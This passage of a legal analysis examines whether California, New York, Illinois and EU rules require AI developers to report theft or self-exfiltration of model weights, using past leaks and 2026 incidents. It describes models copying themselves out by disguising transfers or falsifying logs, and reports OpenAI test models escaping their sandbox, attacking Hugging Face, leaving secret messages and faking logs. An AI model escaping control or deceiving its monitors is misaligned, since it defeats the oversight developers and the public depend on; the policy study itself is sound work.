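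The amount would then be hard to prove. The developer still has the original and can keep selling access to it, so it has lost only exclusive possession. If a model cost $1.5 billion to develop and the leak reduces its commercial value by $300 million, the loss is arguably $300 million, well below the threshold. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count, because all three laws exclude lost equity value. Self-exfiltration could probably meet this test only if the model was extremely valuable and the copy destroyed most of that value, for example by becoming public.

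The deception category is more likely to cover self-exfiltration, since it requires neither an injury nor a financial loss. Whether it applies depends on how the model got out. A model that disguises the transfer as a routine backup or falsifies the logs has used deception to subvert monitoring, but one that uses a permission left open by mistake may not have deceived anyone. The developer must also conclude that the behavior demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A hidden copy of a highly capable model, running where nobody can shut it down, seems likely to meet that requirement. The category covers only deception by the model, so it does not apply to human thieves who deceive the developer.

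Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. If a model tried to copy itself out during internal use, the next assessment should mention it, perhaps weeks or months later. A theft by outsiders does not result from internal use, so these summaries would not normally cover it. Developers also have nothing to summarize if they never assess an incident. Arnold and Llerena warn that rules of this kind can encourage companies to skip assessments or do them less rigorously, unless the law sets minimum requirements for assessments.

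A developer could also create a reporting duty for itself. California and New York require large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and Illinois will do so from 2028. If a developer promises in its framework to tell the government about any theft of weights, breaking that promise violates the law and can lead to a fine, even if the theft injured nobody. But no state requires developers to make this promise. The framework must describe how the developer responds to critical safety incidents, and the definition of those incidents excludes most thefts. A developer that has made the promise can later remove it from the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

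The ban on false statements may matter more. Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and large ones must not mislead the public about their compliance with their frameworks. After a theft, a developer could lawfully say nothing, but it would take a serious legal risk by announcing that its weights had always been secure. The laws protect statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that did not yet know about the theft would be protected.

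Without a new statute, New York could try to require developers to report weight thefts that injure no one. Its amended law lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts this with California, where the agency in charge has no broad power to make rules. Developers would probably object that the legislature had just replaced a definition that covered such thefts, and that an agency can't restore it by regulation. The office could answer that it was adding a separate reporting requirement without changing the definition of a critical safety incident. The statute's wording seems broad enough to support that, but no one can be sure until the office tries.

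### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The first prominent test of California's definition involved a cyberattack by AI models. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities in an isolated environment, with some safety filters switched off. The models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. One of them was more capable than any model OpenAI had released.

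The public accounts describe an attack on another company and don't suggest that the models copied OpenAI's weights. The weights category therefore didn't apply, and in any case nobody had died or been injured. Arnold and Llerena rule out three of the four categories, leaving only deception.

The statute excludes evaluations only in its deception category, and only those "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. Press reports were misleading on this point. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so Arnold and Llerena think that the incident arguably fell outside the exclusion.

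They were less sure about the other elements. They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest to satisfy, because the attack had caused limited financial harm and no physical injury. It was also unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had just used every available means to solve the task, because in July the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide their actions.

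Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Mission Local does not quote either of them explaining which requirement the attack did not meet.

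More evidence of deception emerged after the hearing. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed them to conduct. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like using deception to subvert monitoring, which makes OES's position harder to defend on that element. OES could still rely on the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk, but that question is closer than OES's statement suggests. The statute's list of catastrophic conduct includes both an autonomous cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, so the remaining dispute is whether the incident showed that such conduct had become materially more likely to cause harm on a catastrophic scale.

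OES's view isn't final, because only California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

If the same models had also sent a copy of their weights to an outside server, the weights category would still not have required a report, because nobody was hurt. Any duty to report would again have depended on the deception category and the same argument about catastrophic risk. If a human intruder had taken the weights that week, OpenAI would have had no comparable argument to consider. From 1 January 2027, officials in New York and Illinois will have to apply the same four categories, and OES's reading will not bind them.

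## The European Union: weight theft as a serious cybersecurity breach

If someone steals a frontier model's weights but nobody ever uses the copy, a developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice must still report the theft. The AI Act alone probably doesn't require a report from a developer that hasn't signed, and California law doesn't require one.

### From Article 55 to the Code of Practice

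Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes, requires providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. The definition is in Article 3(49). As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

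- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This condition also requires harm, but it is mostly looser than the American states' conditions. "Indirectly leads to" is easier to satisfy than "results in", so the hospital patient's death would probably count even if the stolen model was only one of several causes. The $5 billion attack on a payment network probably falls outside the state laws, but it looks like serious harm to property under the Act. The Act is narrower than the state laws on injuries, because it requires serious harm to health rather than any bodily injury.

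*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that this definition fits badly with the rest of the Act. The Act is built around risk, but it defines a serious incident as an outcome, meaning a risk that has already materialized. Under that definition, a stolen model that nobody has misused is still only a risk.

According to the same paper, the Act contradicts itself on whether an incident must involve an AI system or an AI model. Article 55 applies to providers of models, while Article 3(49) refers to systems. Under recital 97, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A weight file in storage is therefore not a system, and copying it doesn't make any system malfunction. A court would probably accept an incident in which the model was part of some system, because Article 55 would otherwise be useless. Even then, the theft would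 not involve any of the four harms.

The theft itself probably isn't serious harm to property, even though the weights are valuable and the developer loses exclusive possession of them. The developer still has the original, and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects secret information without creating an exclusive right to it. The definition also seems to be about damage that AI does, not theft of the AI itself.

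A theft might also fall under the category on fundamental rights. Weights can contain personal data that the model memorized in training, so a theft might expose a breach of the security rules in EU data protection law. Inadequate security can be an infringement, but being the victim of a theft is not, so the developer would have to conclude that it had broken data protection law before it had an incident to report, which few companies will be eager to do.

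The Code makes this reasoning unnecessary. In the Future of Life Institute copy, Measure 9.3 lists the events that signatories must report and the deadline for each. Nearly all of them come from Article 3(49), but the Code adds "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". In the earlier hospital example, a signatory would have to report the theft when it noticed it in April, six months before the patient died. It wouldn't need to know who took the weights or what they planned to do, and nobody would have to trace the death to the theft.

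The wording that introduces the list makes it less clear that theft by a human intruder is covered. Signatories must report if "the involvement of their model (directly or indirectly) led to" one of the events. A model that copies itself out has obviously led to the breach, but a human intruder can take the weights without the model doing anything. A signatory that wanted to avoid reporting such a theft could claim that the Code covers only thefts its own model helped to cause. It could add that reports must eventually include a root cause analysis describing the model outputs that led to the incident, and that weights in storage produce no outputs.

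This argument is probably wrong. The drafters put "self-" in parentheses, so they must have meant to include ordinary exfiltration, and the glossary mentions unauthorized actors as well as the model itself. Still, the drafters could have prevented the dispute by requiring signatories to report any serious breach that involves their model.

The causal wording makes more sense when one company's model attacks another company. If developer A's model breaks into developer B's servers and takes B's weights, A has to report because its model led to the breach. B would also have to report if it had signed the Code, because an unauthorized actor has taken its weights.

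### What makes a breach serious

Measure 9.3 contains no test of seriousness. The Code lists both exfiltration and "cyberattacks" as examples of serious breaches, but "serious" has to exclude some cyberattacks. A teenager who uses a chatbot to guess a classmate's password has carried out a cyberattack with the involvement of a model, and the drafters can't have wanted the AI Office to receive a report about that. "Serious" could therefore also exclude some thefts, even though the simplest reading of the list is that exfiltration is always serious.

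The Code exists to limit systemic risk, so it makes sense to judge how serious a theft is by what the thief can now do. Stealing the complete weights of a leading closed model is serious under any interpretation. The theft is probably not serious if the model is obsolete and performs worse than free ones, and the Code's security commitment exempts such models.

The partial and encrypted copies discussed earlier fall in between. If a developer finds that someone took one of 100 shards, it may not know whether the same person took the others by a route it wasn't watching. It seems better to report than to wait for certainty, and the Code makes this fairly easy because a signatory that lacks some of the required information can note what is missing in its first report and add it later.

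Reading the weights without copying them also qualifies in principle, given the glossary's broad definition of exfiltration. Reading a file over a network also involves copying it at least briefly, because the computer that stores the file sends its contents to the reader's computer, which holds them in memory. The developer's logs may show how much data the intruder's program read, but they can't show whether the intruder then saved it, so a rule that covered only copying would depend on a fact that often only the intruder knows.

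An intruder who only opens the file and looks at the weights has accessed them but gained almost nothing, since looking through a trillion weights at 1,000 per second would take nearly 32 years. It is hard to call this a serious breach. A reasonable test would be whether the intruder's software read a substantial part of the file.

The AI Office might also learn of failed thefts through Model Reports. Signatories write one for each model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable and describing how they protect it. They must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation, and the Code gives near misses as an example. The AI Office gets access to the new version within five business days of the signatory confirming the update. If an intruder defeated every protection except the last, no exfiltration would have taken place, but the developer could hardly leave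 its description of its security unchanged.

### Can a voluntary code widen the Act?

A voluntary code of practice can't amend an EU regulation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe codes of practice as containing measures that providers "may implement to comply with their obligations". Such measures can go further than the AI Act requires. A signatory that skips one of these extra measures breaks its commitment, but not necessarily the law.

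The Commission can't fine a company just for departing from the Code. Article 101 of the Act allows fines for infringing the Act itself and for certain failures to cooperate, such as giving misleading answers to a formal request for information. To fine a signatory for hiding a theft that had harmed nobody, the Commission would have to show that Article 55 required a report.

Measure 9.3 lists the breach on the same footing as a death and does not require any further harm, so the natural reading is that a breach is reportable on its own. The signatory could defend itself with another possible reading. Because the measure is about deadlines, it could argue that an event must first be a serious incident under Article 3(49), and that Measure 9.3 then determines only how fast the report is due. The breach category would then serve only to speed up reports about breaches that also cause another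 harm, such as property damage.

This argument would be awkward for a signatory to make, because it told the Commission that it would comply by following the Code. A signatory that doesn't follow the Code can no longer rely on it as evidence of compliance. Article 101 also lets the Commission consider commitments made in a code when it sets the size of a fine. This applies to xAI as much as to OpenAI or Anthropic, since xAI signed the chapter that contains the reporting commitment.

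Meta, by contrast, refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code included measures going far beyond the scope of the Act, and he could have meant measures such as the breach category. If someone stole the weights of an unpublished Meta model and did nothing with them, Meta could argue that the theft caused none of the harms in Article 3(49), that a weight file isn't an AI system, and that it never promised to do more than the Act requires.

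The Commission would have some answers. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that the Commission has already clarified that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, and they cite its guidelines for general-purpose models. Those guidelines mostly deal with which models and companies the Act covers, and they apply to companies whether or not they have signed the Code. They aren't binding, and the Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission also says it will base its enforcement on its own interpretation, so Meta would be taking a risk by ignoring that interpretation.

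In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) published more detailed draft guidance on a different duty, the reporting of serious incidents under Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring. The draft expressly excludes incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk. But both duties use the definition in Article 3(49), so a lawyer might reasonably look to the draft for the meaning of a term like "serious harm to property". The draft provides no support for treating a theft of weights as an incident in itself.

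Companies that haven't signed must also disclose something about their methods. The documents that companies submit to the AI Office include reports on how non-signatories intend to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. If Meta promised in its report to treat weight theft as a serious incident, it would find it hard to change its position after a theft. If Meta left theft out of the report, the AI Office could object before a theft happened.

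The Commission could also avoid the definition by relying on Article 55, which separately requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, whether or not the provider has signed anything. Once the AI Office learned of a theft from a newspaper or a whistleblower, it could ask Meta how the thief got in, and a misleading answer could lead to a fine. But it couldn't ask about a theft that nobody outside Meta knew about, and Meta probably has the better argument from the text that it doesn't have to volunteer the information.

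The table applies the rules to a model that is already on the EU market.

| Event | American state laws | AI Act without the Code | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spy copies the complete weights and nobody misuses them | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Reportable |
| An intruder's software reads the weights, with no sign of a saved copy | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Reportable if it read a substantial part |
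| A gang uses stolen weights to shut down a payment network, causing $5 billion in losses but no injuries | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable as serious harm to property | Reportable from the time of the theft |
| The model sends its own weights to an outside server and no harm follows | Reportable only if it deceived its developer and showed materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not reportable | Reportable |

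### Stolen weights of an unreleased model

The Act is weakest before a model's release, when a theft would matter most. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on a model before the provider places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model, in Article 3(63), has a similar exception for models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before that point. If someone steals a model's weights a month before launch, the developer can argue that the model doesn't yet meet this definition, so the theft can't be a serious incident involving a general-purpose AI model.

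The hacking incidents of summer 2026, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside organizations during tests, made this exemption a political issue. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex (2026) that the Commission should clarify its interpretation as soon as possible. He said the Act needs updating if the exemption covers a model that breaks out of its test environment, because in his view the risk arises when the technology exists rather than when a company offers it to the public.

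Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute thinks the Act's current text is good enough. He told MLex that it can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Other lawyers disagree. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the view that the exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach.

The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as something a company does on purpose to gather data about how a system performs outside the laboratory. A model's accidental escape doesn't fit that definition very well. Uuk's argument is stronger if it rests on the word "activity", because attacking another company's servers isn't a research activity, even if it began as one.

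Neither argument works as well for a theft. The developer's own activity stays in the laboratory even though a copy of the model leaves. The thief's later use of the model clearly isn't research, but it doesn't mean that the developer has placed the model on the market, because that requires supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. Self-exfiltration is closer to an escape, because the developer's own model performs the unauthorized act.

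A more promising approach is to ask how the developer was already using the model. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident case by case. Recital 97 gives this some support, stating that the obligations shouldn't apply to a company's own model used for purely internal processes, provided that these aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model run only by a small research team would probably meet these conditions, but an unreleased model that writes much of the code for the developer's commercial products might not. Lagodinsky considered case-by-case assessment insufficient for legal certainty, and it would probably leave a security team that has just discovered a theft unsure whether it must report it.

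Signatories can rely less on the exemption because their reporting commitment also covers development before release. They could still argue that the Act doesn't apply to an unreleased model and so can't be used to enforce the commitment. The difference between what signatories have promised and what the Commission can punish is therefore greatest for unreleased models.

The developer's duties change again when it launches the stolen model. Suppose the theft happens in May and the developer releases the model in July. From July the developer must assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks, which should include the risk from somebody else having a copy. The Act has no clear rule on whether the May theft then becomes reportable. A signatory would at least have to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time of the launch, or an interim version if the full report was late. It would be hard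 to describe the model's security honestly in that report without mentioning the theft.

### How the EU handled the 2026 incidents

OpenAI notified the AI Office after its models attacked Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta, citing the same article, argue that the duty to report was unclear because the attack caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property.

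The Code makes the question easier for OpenAI, because the company signed it and the Code's breach category mentions cyberattacks. Under the Act alone, the case for a duty to report seems weak, because the financial harm would have to amount to serious harm to property, and Arnold and Llerena describe it as limited. A company that hadn't signed the Code could probably have defended a decision not to report the same actions by its own model. As with a theft of weights, the legal problem is that a serious breach can occur without any of the harms in Article 3(49).

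Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published in September 2026, describes two other cases that OpenAI didn't report. According to independent security researchers, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the attempted exploitation. In the second case, its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report about RubyGems, and Euractiv reports that it hadn't reported the website incident either.

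Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly, though it notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be. The evidence is consistent with this, but it covers only three cases. A company that took the same approach to its weights would presumably report a confirmed theft of a complete model, but might not report a week of suspicious logins to the machines that store it.

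By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies around the world, in what MLex calls its first regulatory move under the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in particular. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found these insufficient, according to Constantin's account of the Euronews report. The requests to leading developers covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

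These inquiries had not become formal proceedings by early December. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had also asked whether the attacks affected any organizations based in the EU.

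Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The research exemption is an obstacle to this theory, but perhaps not for every model involved. MLex describes the models that attacked Hugging Face as unreleased, whereas Arnold and Llerena describe one as unreleased and identify the other as GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market, the exemption would not cover testing it, because the exemption applies only to activity "before" market placement.

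Timing could cause another dispute, because the attack on Hugging Face happened a few weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't fine it for what happened in July. The Commission could reply that the conduct was already unlawful, or focus on anything that continued into August, such as inadequate risk assessment.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million. Article 93 also lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and WSGR lists this among the Commission's powers. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that the AI Office can only impose fines and can't restrict a model's availability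 in Europe, which appears to be wrong. He is more convincing on the practical point that a recall may achieve little if the model remains available on the internet. A recall would also do nothing about a copy on a thief's server.

A formal investigation might not settle whether the Act requires companies to report stolen weights. If the Commission fined OpenAI or Anthropic for poor risk assessment, it wouldn't need to interpret Article 3(49). The Court of Justice could interpret the article if a company challenged a fine for failing to report, but the Commission would first have to find an unreported incident and be willing to defend its broad reading in court.

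## Past leaks and intrusions under today's definitions

If today's rules had applied since 2022, neither California nor the EU's Code of Practice would have required developers to report the best-known leaks of model weights, because the leaked models were trained with far too little computing power to be covered. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which train much larger models, have also had thefts and intrusions, but nobody has shown that anyone took their weights or even read them.

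New York and Illinois use California's definition of an incident, so the California results hold there too. The EU results assume that each developer had signed the Code. Meta has refused to sign. Under the AI Act alone, a leak that harms nobody is probably not reportable, however large the model.

### Leaks of complete weights

NovelAI is a subscription service that generates stories and anime-style pictures. On 6 October 2022 an intruder broke into the GitHub account and other storage where the service's owner, Anlatan, kept its code. The company's image model was soon circulating by torrent, which lets users download a file in pieces from one another. Anlatan sent GitHub a takedown notice about repositories that helped people get "our model and development code", and wrote that it had caught the same user distributing them once before. A takedown notice can remove files from one website,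 but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded them.

The theft was a clear case of unauthorized exfiltration, since an outsider took a complete, working model, but the model was trained with too little computing power to meet today's definitions. Anlatan had built it by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, a free image model whose developers reported about 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100 chips. Each chip can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second at the usual precision, so even at full speed throughout, the training used about 1.7 × 10^23 operations (150,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10^14). Anlatan's fine-tuning would have had to use nearly 60 times that much to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25, and nearly 600 times to reach the American 10^26, which a small subscription company could not have paid for.

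Chips in real training runs often run at less than half their top speed, so the true figure for Stable Diffusion was probably below 10^23, which is roughly the threshold for a general-purpose model in the European Commission's guidelines. The NovelAI model might therefore have fallen outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

A similar leak today could expose a gap in the state laws. Suppose a startup fine-tunes a free model that somebody else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and an intruder steals the result. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a model's total computing power includes the original training run, so the startup's version is arguably a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and the startup has used very little. The original developer used enough but didn't make the stolen version. Probably neither would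 have to report the theft, even if somebody died. This gap isn't very worrying, because the thief could have downloaded the original model for free and had most of the same abilities.

Nobody has publicly linked the NovelAI leak to a death or injury, and an anime image generator is unlikely to cause either. A stolen image model is more likely to be used to make sexual images of real people. The laws differ on whether that kind of harm counts. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code includes serious harm to mental health, but "bodily injury" in a statute usually excludes distress with no physical effect.

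In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone leaked them through a torrent posted on the message board 4chan. Someone else then proposed adding the link to Meta's own GitHub page, supposedly to save the company bandwidth. The leaker was never publicly identified, but was presumably an approved researcher or someone who got the files from one. Meta asked websites to take down copies but defended its method of releasing the model.

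Meta had published enough detail for anyone to check LLaMA against the thresholds. Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per weight to make its prediction. The training software then needs about twice as many operations to work out how to adjust the weights. That makes six operations per weight per token, so the total is approximately

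C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For the largest LLaMA model, N was 65 billion and D was 1.4 trillion:

C = 6 × (65 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 operations

This is about 1/18 of the EU threshold and about 1/180 of the American one. Meta also reported about 1.02 million hours of training on A100 chips, which gives an upper limit of 1.1 × 10^24 operations, still well below both thresholds. The total for all four models, about 9.4 × 10^23, is also below both.

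The size of a model's file is a poor guide to its legal status. A model with 65 billion weights takes up 130 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, however long the developer trains it. If Meta had trained its model on 26 trillion tokens, the model would have passed the EU threshold with no change in file size. That amount of text would have been extraordinary in early 2023, but by 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba was training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens.

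Within two weeks of the LLaMA leak, a programmer had released software that ran the smaller versions on an ordinary laptop, and Stanford researchers had spent less than $600 fine-tuning the smallest one to follow instructions. In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive about the risk of spam, fraud, malware and harassment. None of these normally involves bodily injury, so the leak would not have met the American harm condition even if the senators' fears had come true.

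In January 2024 an account called Miqu Dev uploaded a language model with 70 billion weights to Hugging Face. Users noticed that it answered much like the models of Mistral AI, a French developer. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic" employee of a customer with early access. He suggested on the download page that the uploader consider crediting Mistral, and did not demand that Hugging Face delete the files.

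The Miqu files were compressed copies, the largest using about five bits per weight. Someone soon converted them back to 16-bit numbers to make the model easier to fine-tune, although this couldn't restore the lost precision. The example supports treating a compressed copy as a copy of the weights, since people could run, study and build on it.

Mensch said that Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2, and finished on the day it released its first public model, in September 2023. Llama 2's largest version had 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so Meta's training took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations. Mistral would have needed to train on another 22 trillion tokens to bring the total to 10^25, or about 236 trillion to reach 10^26. Neither figure is plausible for a company that was only a few months old.

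### The same leaks from a frontier model

Training compute alone decides all three cases, so they don't show how the other parts of the definitions would work. Suppose the same leaks had involved a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations.

In California, the result would be the same. Each leak would count as exfiltration of the weights, or at least as unauthorized access by the people who downloaded them. But the developer would have no duty to tell OES unless the leak caused death or injury, even if it knew that thousands of people had its best model. SB 53 also encourages voluntary reports about smaller models, but only of "critical safety incidents", so a leak of their weights would also have to cause death or injury to qualify.

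A theft like NovelAI's would clearly be reportable under the Code. Leaks like LLaMA's and Miqu's would be harder to classify, because the Code's glossary defines exfiltration as access to weights, or their transfer, "from their secure storage". Meta had already sent LLaMA to approved researchers, so the leaked copy probably came from one of their machines, and Miqu came from a customer. A signatory could argue that a copy on a customer's computer isn't in secure storage, and that the person who leaked it was authorized to have it.

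If this argument succeeded, a developer could avoid reporting leaks by giving its weights to customers with poor security. The AI Office would surely reject the argument, and the Code's purpose supports a broader reading. The drafters could remove the problem by deleting the reference to secure storage, which the state laws do not include.

Public leaks could also widen an exemption in the Code's security commitment, which covers models less capable than one that anyone can download. If a thief posted the world's most capable model online, every other developer could claim the exemption for its own models. This would be partly reasonable, because attackers would have less reason to steal a worse model. But a torrent can be slow or contain altered files, and other developers' models may have dangerous abilities that the leaked one lacks. The exemption would be safer if the comparison were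 limited to models that their developers chose to publish.

### Stolen documents, messages and recordings

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole information about how to build an AI supercomputer. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

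A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the theft counts. The espionage counts required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as finding no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

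On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Descriptions of him as a convicted spy were accurate for about seven months but are now out of date.

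Neither the state laws nor the Code would require Google to report this theft. The state definition covers only the weights. The Code's "associated assets of a model" might include software for running a model, but "of a model" suggests something tied to a particular one, and Ding's documents described infrastructure that Google could use for many models.

Ding's method would also have been impractical for stealing weights. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, prosecutors told the jury that he copied documents into Apple's Notes app and saved them as PDFs. If a page of plain text takes up about 3 kilobytes, 2,000 pages come to 6 megabytes. A two-terabyte weight file is more than 300,000 times larger. Limits on outbound traffic are among the better defences against weight theft, but they would do little to stop someone like Ding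 because the files he took were so much smaller.

Even if he had found a way to take Google's weights, the models of that period were too small to meet either threshold. PaLM, the largest language model Google had described publicly, had 540 billion weights and was trained on 780 billion tokens. The same formula gives about 2.5 × 10^24 operations for its training, a quarter of the EU threshold. An engineer who did the same thing at Google today could probably reach models above both thresholds. The Code would then require a report, but California would still require one only if someone was hurt.

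The espionage counts are also a reason not to make a reporting rule depend on the thief's motive. More than four years passed between Ding's first uploads and the ruling on his intent, and an appeal is still pending. A developer that has just discovered a theft has much less evidence than the court had. California and the EU both leave motive out of their definitions.

In 2026, AI agents from Cathedral, a security startup, found ways into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours, according to Chowdhary (2026), *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they got in through third-party software. *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator AiSeek, lists meeting notes, details of pay and job offers,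 and Slack messages among the exposed data. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had gained limited access. It said that it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it shut off the access the same day, and that the agents did not reach source code or model weights.

Anthropic, which has published a framework under SB 53 as a large frontier developer, clearly meets the computing threshold. But according to the company, nobody accessed its weights, and nobody has reported an injury, so California's weights category doesn't apply.

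The two companies disagree about whether Cathedral had permission. Anthropic says Cathedral broke the rules of the company's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, while Cathedral says it followed research standards. If the agents had read the weights, whether the access was "unauthorized" would have depended on how this dispute was resolved. A company that invites researchers to test its defences presumably authorizes only what its rules allow, so a researcher with good intentions could still cause an incident by exceeding those rules.

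The EU analysis is less straightforward because the Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches in general. Under its glossary, "including" introduces an incomplete list, so a breach can be serious even if nobody took weights. Leaked salaries and meeting notes probably don't qualify, since they create no systemic risk. The company whose model powered Cathedral's agents would also have to decide whether to report the breach. That company could be Anthropic or OpenAI, even though the stolen data belonged to Anthropic. Either could still reasonably argue that the breach wasn't serious enough to report.

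A break-in that almost reached the weights could be a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss would be a reason to update the Model Report. Whether Cathedral's intrusion was a near miss depends on how well Anthropic had separated its business systems from its weights. If the agents had no route from one to the other, it was not a near miss.

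The speed of the intrusion is more worrying than the stolen data. The Code defines non-state outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on an operation. Cathedral's agents needed less than half a day. They attacked business software, which is usually easier to get into than the systems that store model weights, so their success doesn't show that the weights were poorly protected. But a definition based on human working time already looks dated, since a small team with good agents can now try far more routes into a system than ten people could.

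People have also gained access to a restricted model without accessing its weights. In April 2026, members of a private Discord channel used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected partners because of its hacking ability. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, citing Bloomberg, reports that they got in on the day of the announcement with the credentials of a member who was an Anthropic contractor. They also used information from a data leak at another company, and reportedly used the model for harmless purposes. Fortune (2026) reported that they still had access when the story was published.

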